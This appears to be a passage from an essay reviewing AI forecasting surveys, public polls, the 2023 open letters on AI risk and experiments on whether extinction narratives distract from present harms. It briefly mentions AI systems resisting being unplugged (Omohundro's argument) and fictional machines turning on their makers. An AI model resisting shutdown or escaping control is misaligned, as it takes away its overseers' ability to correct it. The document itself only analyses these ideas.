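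Each researcher received one of the two questions at random. There were 1,714 answers about tasks and 774 about occupations, so it is unlikely that the optimists all happened to get the question about tasks. The gap also appeared in earlier surveys. In 2016, 352 researchers answered the same pair of questions, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that they gave full automation an even chance of arriving within 122 years, again much later than their date for high-level machine intelligence. In 2022, the dates were 2164 for full automation and 2060 for high-level machine intelligence.

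The dates 2047 and 2116 come from averaging all the respondents' forecasts, and a typical researcher did not write down either one. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's pairs, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. A minority who think an event is very unlikely can make that year much later. If 40% of respondents gave the event almost no chance this century, the other 60% would have to be 83% sure of it, on average, before the overall average reached 50%.

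The later date is also partly an extrapolation. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and for full automation the last of these was 2073, 50 years ahead. Their curves had to be extended another four decades to reach 2116. The forecasts are much closer at the 10% level, which the combined forecast reached in 2027 for high-level machine intelligence and in 2037 for full automation. Researchers asked about occupations therefore still gave some chance to an early date, but mostly allowed for a much longer wait.

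### Why the second date is so late

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possible explanations. One is that respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks, so those who feared a war or a collapse might have given later dates for occupations. But even if respondents were certain that machines would master every occupation by 2116 in an undisturbed world, they would have to think a lasting disruption 50% likely to lower their overall estimate to 50%.

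The survey contains some evidence against another possibility, that respondents thought of tasks as desk work and of occupations as including manual work. People in the occupation group were asked to name a job that would be among the last to become automatable. The largest category of answers was computer and mathematical work, with 91. Science came next with 77, ahead of healthcare with 56. The researchers were mostly thinking of jobs like their own, and programming has since turned out to be one of the kinds of work that AI agents do best.

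A third possibility is that respondents ignored the instruction about feasibility. The word "occupation", unlike "task", brings to mind employers, unions and professional licences, all of which slow the adoption of a machine that already works. This is plausible, but the survey didn't ask respondents what they had in mind.

The order of the questions probably mattered too. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to resist automation. The other group was asked directly about "every task", which is easy to agree to without picturing a hard case. Another result fits this explanation. When Grace and colleagues asked about single tasks, the combined forecast for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems,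 was 27 years. That was three years longer than the forecast for every task, even though "every task" should include solving such a problem.

A further experiment could separate these explanations by asking some researchers about particular occupations before asking about tasks. If their date for tasks then moved towards 2116, the question order would be responsible. The existing design shows that the wording, instructions and preceding questions together affect the answers, but not which of them does.

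### Other effects of wording

Grace and colleagues ran a cleaner test of how the form of the question affects forecasts. They gave half of the respondents a probability, such as 50%, and asked in what year high-level machine intelligence would be that likely. They gave the other half a number of years and asked how likely it would be by then. Both groups saw the same definition, but the first put an even chance 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers. The 17-year gap between the groups was larger than the survey's most newsworthy result, a 13-year drop in the forecast between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared.

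Answers about catastrophe show a similar problem. Respondents gave a median 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Other respondents gave a median 10% chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Grace and colleagues also mention an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Graduates who first saw the odds of other rare events gave much lower estimates.

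The survey also asked about Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, describing a feedback loop in which AI systems do nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent thought the argument about as likely as not to be broadly correct. But the median chance of explosive progress within two years of high-level machine intelligence was only 20%, and the median chance that AI would be vastly better than humans by then was 10%. The different periods explain some of the gap, but researchers also seem more willing to accept the argument than to predict its consequences by a given date. These answers hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, although the expected date of high-level machine intelligence changed considerably. Respondents seem to have recognized that the date of human-level AI is a separate question from the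 size of the exponent in the growth law.

The questions also differ in who does the acting. In the definition of high-level machine intelligence, "unaided machines" do the work. For individual tasks, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system in less than a year if it chose to. The second wording reminds respondents that progress depends on somebody's decision.

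About 70% of the researchers wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, but they disagreed about how fast AI should progress. Asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower progress, 38% chose faster progress, and 27% chose the current pace. Expecting human-level AI by a particular date therefore doesn't lead directly to demanding a pause or a race.

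### Who answers, and the 15-to-25-year habit

The choice of respondents can affect a forecast as much as the wording of the questions. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an influential survey in 2012 and 2013, but *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of their 170 respondents came from a list of the most cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on AGI. People who devote their careers to building general intelligence are likely to think it can be done fairly soon.

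Published predictions also have a selection problem, because nobody has to publish one. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these put it 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were made. Such a date is close enough to make the subject urgent but far enough away that the forecaster will not soon be proved wrong. Kurzweil's forecast of 24 years, from 2005 to 2029, falls within this range, and Vinge's of 30 years is a little outside it.

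The clustering of forecasts around twenty years is a reason for caution, but it does not prove that forecasters were guessing. If the obstacles to AI kept turning out larger than expected, an honest forecaster in each decade could have arrived at about twenty years. The failure of early predictions also does not show that a later one will fail, since someone who always predicts human-level AI in twenty years will eventually be right if it is ever built.

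Armstrong and Sotala also reported, because of a spreadsheet error, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Writers often repeated this as proof that expertise is worthless for predicting AI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who also led the researcher surveys, traced the finding to the error in 2016, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When AI Impacts sorted the predictions by profession, AGI researchers expected human-level AI considerably sooner than other AI researchers did, though this could reflect who joins each group as much as what its members know.

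### Forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked them about AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100.

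The definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. However, a footnote to the same article describes the milestone as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system could be better than nine professionals in ten and still be worse than the best one, so even a careful survey can give readers two different definitions of AGI.

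The forecasts also assume that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On that assumption, the median forecasts were a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. If one forecaster held all the median views, their overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be half of 80%, or 40%. Their overall chance would reach 50% only when the conditional forecast reached 62.5%, which a straight line between the two forecasts puts at about 2057. A newspaper that reported "experts expect AGI by 2050" would therefore give a date about seven years too early.

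The panelists also forecast AGI only indirectly, by predicting when more than half of the panel would agree that it exists. This gives the question a clear answer, but a panel may take years to agree that a machine has passed a disputed test, or may agree too soon. Such wording had already caused problems for the Forecasting Research Institute. Comments on *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, describe how the institute revised its first report after critics objected to how it had presented a question about scenarios. Like the AGI question, that one asked panelists to predict what the panel would think.

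Surveys with looser or stricter definitions can still produce similar dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a late 2019 survey that asked when machines would be able to do "every or almost every" task that humans can do. The date given for a 50% chance was 2060, about the same as in surveys that required every task. Respondents may pay little attention to such qualifications, or they may expect the last few tasks to follow quickly.

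| Survey | What machines must be able to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* | Every or almost every human task | 2060 |
| 2022, earlier round of the survey by Grace and colleagues | Every task, more cheaply than people | 2060 |
| 2022, same survey | Every occupation, more cheaply than people | 2164 |
| 2023, Grace and colleagues | Every task, more cheaply than people | 2047 |
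| 2023, same survey | Every occupation, more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| 2026, experts of the Forecasting Research Institute | Nearly all non-physical work, at up to five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The table's 2023 and 2026 results can't show that experts grew more pessimistic, because the 2026 panel includes economists and policy researchers and its question leaves out physical work. When the institute asked the same people one of its questions again after nine months, their expectations rose. That question used a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. On average, experts in 2026 gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, a 24% chance that it would matter as much as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would compare with the rise of humans. Even so, *The Longitudinal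 Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

Some shorter-term predictions can already be checked. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete with 80% success, based on how long a human expert would need. When the 2026 survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The forecasters correctly expected the record to rise, but they were on course to greatly underestimate how fast.

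Their forecasts for mathematics were further off. The 2023 respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem by about 2050, and the median expert in the 2025 study by Murphy and colleagues gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). These two cases are a reason to suspect that expert dates for intellectual work are too late, but they are not a fair sample, because famous successes attract more attention than missed milestones. A proper test would score all 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, including installing the electrical wiring in a new home,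 which respondents put 17 years away.

### Anthropic's staff and other Americans

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and the American public mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

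Anthropic sells AI and published the survey itself, so it benefits if readers believe that the people closest to the technology expect the most from it. Its employees gain if the company does well, and people who doubt that AI will matter much have little reason to apply there. The staff answers are useful evidence of what people inside a leading company believe, but not an independent check on the company's forecasts.

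The two samples also differ in ways that affect the numbers. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports that the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted their answers to match the population. Half of them answered about 2027 and half about 2030. The 1,334 employees took an unweighted internal poll and answered only about 2030.

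Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the public answered "don't know", and the analysis excluded those answers. Including them would have lowered the share of the public expecting a Nobel-level discovery from 39% to between 31% and 34%. Employees could skip a question but could not answer "don't know". When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the public's share rose to 44%. These differences are far too small to explain the gap between employees and the public, but they show that the public's figure is only approximate.

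The question was when AI could perform each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use it to do so. A machine could make a single brilliant discovery without being able to do every office job, so the 91% is not a forecast of AGI by 2030 and is compatible, at least in principle, with the institute's date of 2050.

Staff and the public mostly agreed about what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment in general. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the two groups disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and how much time it will save, and much less about how an economy works.

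### What the public expects and fears

General polls more often measure whether people expect AI to do good than when they expect it to match humans, and their results also depend on the answer options. The Pew Research Center found that 56% of AI experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the same period and found that 57.5% of experts but 42% of the public expected a positive effect. Pew let people answer that the effect would be equally positive and negative, and 33% of the public did. The surveys also differed in date and sample, so the higher public figure is poor evidence that Americans have become more positive about AI.

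A later poll suggests a gloomier mood. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of over 7,300 adults in which overall sentiment about AI scored 42 out of 100. People expected AI to help the economy grow, but not to create jobs. Among nearly 52,000 Americans whom Anthropic (2026) surveyed in late 2025, the two most common fears were job loss (64%) and people becoming mentally dependent on AI (56%), neither of which requires superintelligence.

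Polls that ask about superintelligence tend to come from organisations with a position on it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published a survey of 2,000 US adults in October 2025. It found that 64% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, or that nobody should do so until it was proven safe and controllable. That figure combines people who would accept superintelligence under conditions with people who would never accept it, and the two groups would want different laws. The figure also measures what people want, so it is weak evidence of whether they think superintelligence is coming.

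Interviews can show more of the reasoning behind such answers. For *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans interviewed 30 AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023, and used software to find recurring topics in millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. Their study is about how people interpret AI, so it gives no percentages for public opinion. They found three ongoing debates: whether people design an AI system from the top down or its abilities emerge as it grows, whether it is a passive tool or something like a "digital mind", and whether to slow AI development or speed it up.

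People can combine positions in these debates in many ways. One person may regard AI as only a tool and still want to slow it down because of its effect on jobs, while another may believe in digital minds and want to build them sooner. Researchers cannot distinguish these views with a poll that covers only expected dates or only approval. Anthis and colleagues also found that professionals used these interpretations to cope with practical difficulties, such as keeping up with the news, talking to relatives about their work, and deciding who is responsible for AI's effects.

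### Where the expectations come from

Fiction is often blamed for popular ideas about AI. In *Life, but not as we know it*, Goode (2018) traces these stories from Čapek's 1921 play about rebellious robot workers to HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Skynet in *The Terminator*. In them, a machine becomes conscious and then turns on its makers, so strong AI in Searle's sense is combined with a struggle for power. Goode also treats talk of the singularity as a source of popular images of AI. Journalists use Skynet both to frighten readers and to mock those who are frightened. Goode still defends such stories, because a technical subject set in the future needs something vivid to draw people into the debate.

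This interpretation is based on films and articles and does not measure their effect on audiences. The polls support it only partly. If films were the main source of people's fears, one might expect more people to fear an uprising of machines than job loss. But people may fear job loss more because it is the nearer danger, and fiction has also linked robots with work, since Čapek's robots were cheap labour.

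Using AI may also raise people's expectations of it. Sacher and colleagues think that Anthropic's staff expect more partly because of their experience with it. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff but only 26% of the public said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. This is only a correlation, and people who expect a lot from AI are also more likely to use it and to work for a company that makes it. The 13-year shift in researchers' expectations after ChatGPT appeared doesn't show that use was the cause either, since they were reading the news as well as trying the product.

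To test how using AI affects people's forecasts, researchers could give a capable agent to randomly chosen workers for several months, withhold it from others, and ask both groups for their forecasts before and after. A similar trial could compare people who watch *The Terminator* with people who watch something else, though watching one film would only weakly approximate a lifetime of exposure to such films.

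Most existing experiments concern smaller effects. The randomly assigned wording in Grace and colleagues' survey shows that a question can, within minutes, change the date a researcher reports, though probably not what the researcher believes about AI. Anthis and colleagues cite others in which experimenters described the same chatbot in different ways, such as a toddler or a trained professional, to test whether the description affected how warm and competent it seemed. Experiments with headlines about existential risk come closer to testing the influence of the news, but they measure how worried people are, not when they expect AI to match humans.

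## The 2023 open letters and the dispute over distraction

In the spring of 2023, two American non-profit organisations collected signatures for warnings about advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. The Center for AI Safety published a single sentence about the risk of human extinction. The signatories included some of the people building the technology, and within months political leaders were quoting the sentence in speeches. Other AI researchers objected that talk of extinction was drawing attention and money away from the harm AI was already doing. Two political scientists in Zurich later ran experiments to test part of that objection.

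### A six-month pause and a single sentence

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) came out in late March, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose it if the labs could not arrange one quickly. Labs and outside experts were to spend the time writing shared safety rules that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

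The signatories also asked for other measures, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute stressed that it was not asking to halt all AI research or the use of systems already on the market.

The letter made its case largely through questions. It asked whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, whether they should automate away all the jobs, and whether they should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The word "minds" suggests strong AI in Searle's sense, but the argument for a pause doesn't depend on strong AI. The letter was clearer than most earlier texts about who was acting. It described labs in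 an "out-of-control race" and objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders".

Kahn (2023), reporting for *Fortune* on 29 March, counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI was developing AI models. The total eventually passed 31,000. No leading lab paused, no government imposed a moratorium, and Musk announced his own AI company in July 2023.

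The Center for AI Safety published its statement on 30 May that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. No leader of Meta signed.

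According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short statement would show them how many experts shared it. The statement calls for no law, pause or budget. It describes a risk of extinction "from AI" without naming a company or government as a cause or making anyone responsible for preventing it. This helps to explain how the head of an AI company and a scientist alarmed by that company could both sign. Signing also committed a chief executive to very little, whereas the pause letter called for six months without training a better model.

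### What the politicians did with the sentence

In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen read the whole statement to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address* (von der Leyen, 2023). After describing AI's "very real threats", she asked members to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible. The Commission had proposed the Act two years before the statement was written. She also wanted a global panel on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and announced that AI start-ups would be able to use Europe's supercomputers.

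The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the same sentence on 26 October, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) warned that in the most extreme cases people could lose control of AI altogether, through what he called "super intelligence". But he also told listeners not to lose sleep over this, and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. He chose "not to rush to regulate" because he doubted anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme.

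Von der Leyen and Sunak therefore drew opposite conclusions about legislation from the same sentence. Each used it to support a policy they already favoured, so their quoting it is good evidence that the statement reached them, but not that it changed their minds. The £100 million that Sunak said Britain had already invested in an AI taskforce is also poor evidence of the statement's influence, because the government had announced that money in April, after the pause letter but before the extinction statement.

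The summit offers somewhat better evidence. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported that Sunak wanted participating governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) does refer to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The 28 countries and the European Union that endorsed it did not mention extinction or superintelligence, and they also affirmed the need to address bias, privacy and fairness.

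In the declaration, the governments warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same words appear in the recital on systemic risk in the AI Act, which European lawmakers were still negotiating when the declaration was issued. The worry thus passed into a legal text, although in much milder wording than that of the open letters.

The idea may have spread further through people than through quotations. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) point out that in October 2024 Bengio, who had signed both letters, became chair of one of the working groups drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes provisions on loss of control. His appointment gave one of the letters' best-known supporters a direct part in writing rules, though the Commission could have chosen him for his scientific standing even if there had been no letters.

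Bareis and colleagues also cite a Californian bill, SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. It would have required safety tests for AI models and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so it is strong evidence that the extinction debate affected what legislators discussed, but weaker evidence that the debate affected the law. Their other American example is less convincing. They suggest that the venture capitalists Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped to move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of US policy through their ties to Vice President JD Vance. Andreessen is one of the best-known opponents of that agenda, so we would expect his influence to weaken it.

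None of these documents separates the effect of the letters from that of GPT-4, which had alarmed many people before they read either letter. Drafts of the speeches, or interviews with the officials who wrote them, might show what each leader would have proposed without the statement.

### From a pause to a prohibition

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched a third appeal, which Bloomberg reported that day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Its signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and controllably. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

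| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Risk of extinction from AI | Development of superintelligence |
| Request | A pause, by government order if necessary | That the risk be a global priority | A prohibition |
| When it could end | After six months or more | No end stated | When scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
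| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |

A prohibition is a tougher demand than a pause, but the 2025 statement applied only to superintelligence, so companies could keep improving their models for years as long as they stopped short of it. A lab can at least tell whether it is about to train something larger than GPT-4, but nobody knows in advance which training run will produce superintelligence. The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. One of them, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause of 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

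The new coalition was politically much broader. It included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, as well as evangelical leaders and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatures soon after the launch. By August 2026 the total had passed 134,000, more than four times the pause letter's.

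The number of signatures depends on how many willing people a campaign reaches, so it cannot show what a population thinks. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded from its poll of the same month that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll found that 5% supported the current state of unregulated development. The other 95% would include anyone who was undecided or who wanted a race with a few rules, so the figure doesn't support his claim.

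In his announcement, Hardin presents companies as driving events and complains that nobody building these systems has asked for the public's consent. In 2023, critics of the institute had accused it of ignoring this problem.

### The critics' case

The pause letter's first footnote cites a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Its authors were appalled by the citation and replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) that the harms of AI "are real and present" and follow from the acts of people and corporations. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking, but thought these were overshadowed by "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds.

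They said the letter did not address three kinds of harm: exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media that reproduces systems of oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also argued that humanlike descriptions of AI lead people to trust its output too much and to blame the wrong party when something goes wrong. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders", they wrote, which is also Johnson and Verdicchio's argument about sociotechnical blindness. They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for their products' output. They also wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers, artists and immigrants facing automated border controls, to have a say.

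In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's authors, complained that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4" and said that ignoring current harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Reuters also reported that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

The letter's first question was about propaganda, it called for liability and watermarks, and it objected to the power of technology leaders, so the charge that it left out every present harm is too strong. It did leave out the workers and the data, and the critics were right that its most memorable passages were about the future. But they also treated "human-competitive intelligence" as a fantasy, a view that the general-purpose models of late 2026 have made outdated. Their argument about accountability doesn't depend on the machines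 being weak, and it becomes more important as the machines do more.

In 2024, Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile P. Torres asked why so many companies want to build AGI. They trace the ambition to seven overlapping movements, which they call the TESCREAL bundle: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body. Longtermists give great moral weight to the enormous number of people who might live in the far future.

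Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind these movements go back to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that much of that tradition's racism, classism and contempt for disabled people survives among those building AGI, whose systems harm marginalised groups. They also accuse these people of using the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to escape accountability. They see those who promise utopia and those who warn of extinction as closely related, because both assume that AGI is the most important thing in the world. Gebru told Time that many people want to imagine a sentient machine with no humans involved, and that this helps to hide the poorly paid workers behind it.

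Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a defence of the criticised movements, objects that Torres treats repellent thought experiments as evidence of a repellent ideology. Analytic moral philosophers of every kind use such thought experiments, including ones about whether to lie to a Nazi at the door. The defence has a point, because considering a horrible choice doesn't mean wanting it. It answers Gebru and Torres's historical argument less well. But even if they are entirely right about where these ideas came from, the origins of a belief don't determine whether AI could get out of control. The history is more relevant to who should be trusted to define "benefiting humanity".

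Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should give up trying to build an all-purpose system and work instead on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. The Future of Life Institute disagrees bitterly with them about what is wrong with AGI, but by 2025 it was making a very similar proposal, for controllable tools that address specific problems in health, energy and education.

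Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers from the extinction debate and found many bold claims with little support. A considerable proportion of the papers tied losing control of AI to the machine becoming conscious, sentient or self-aware, which makes the danger depend on strong AI in Searle's sense. That criticism of those papers is fair, but it doesn't apply to Steve Omohundro's argument about machines that resist being unplugged, which doesn't require them to have feelings. The review also left out books, blogs and reports, where much of the debate takes place.

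### Can people worry about both?

The critics' most widely repeated claim was that fear of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Nature* put it in the headline of a June 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had already answered for the signatories in his organisation's press release. He wanted governments and companies to deal with misuse and misinformation and also confront the possibility that future AI could threaten human existence. He said that few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19 and that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the youth organisation Encode Justice published a joint letter on "present harms and emerging threats" that asked for three US policies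 to address both.

That shows that one organisation can campaign on both, but not that the public or a parliament will have enough attention for both. The critics argue that attention is scarce, so a minister who spends an hour on superintelligence has one hour less for biased hiring software. But a frightening story may instead make people more interested in everything about AI, including its ordinary failures. For a long time, both sides argued without evidence of which effect was larger.

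### The headline experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose hypotheses to fit the results.

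Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to human existence, a second read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

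Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing a given kind of harm, how likely that harm was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. If extinction stories distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should rate those harms lower than the control group did.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
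| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
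| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they were testing 69 hypotheses, and three or four of that many p-values would likely fall below 0.05 by chance alone.

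The headlines moved people about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale towards thinking that AI could cause a catastrophe, as intended. They did not make people think AI was less capable of causing immediate harm, or that such harm was less likely. All five effects on views of immediate harm were positive, though only one was clearly distinguishable from zero.

The exception is the second experiment's drop of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms, as the critics would predict. After adjustment, the drop narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the third experiment did not reproduce it. The third experiment's figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a drop as large as the earlier one would be surprising. The simple average of the two results is a drop of less than 0.2 points on a ten-point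 scale. A small distraction effect on this measure therefore remains possible, but a large one is unlikely.

Regardless of what they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which is odd given that existential harms could include human extinction. Perhaps people give high ratings to anything alarming, in which case a ten-point scale poorly measures how much worse extinction would be.

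Both camps can easily read too much into these results. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary sympathetic to existential-risk concerns, takes them as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Its title goes further and implies that one worry tends to increase the other. The first experiment supports that idea, but the third supports it only weakly. Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

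The experiments also measured concern, while the critics were mostly talking about attention. Someone can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a newspaper editor who puts extinction on the front page has to leave another story off. Participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, which is very different from a year of news coverage. They were also members of the public, not legislators or foundation directors.

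Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public engagement because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find nothing in the story that relates to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose more when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, campaigners who want action on extinction risk have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

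### Parliamentary time, grants and news space

No experiment has tested whether talk of extinction uses up legislators' time or donors' money, and the available evidence is mixed.

The Bletchley summit is the critics' best example. Three of its four discussions of risk dealt with dangers such as misuse and loss of control, and only one with threats to democracy, civil rights and fairness. Time at a two-day meeting is fixed, so one subject did displace another. The British government explained that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. Whether the summit set back work on those problems depends on whether those bodies and governments addressed them.

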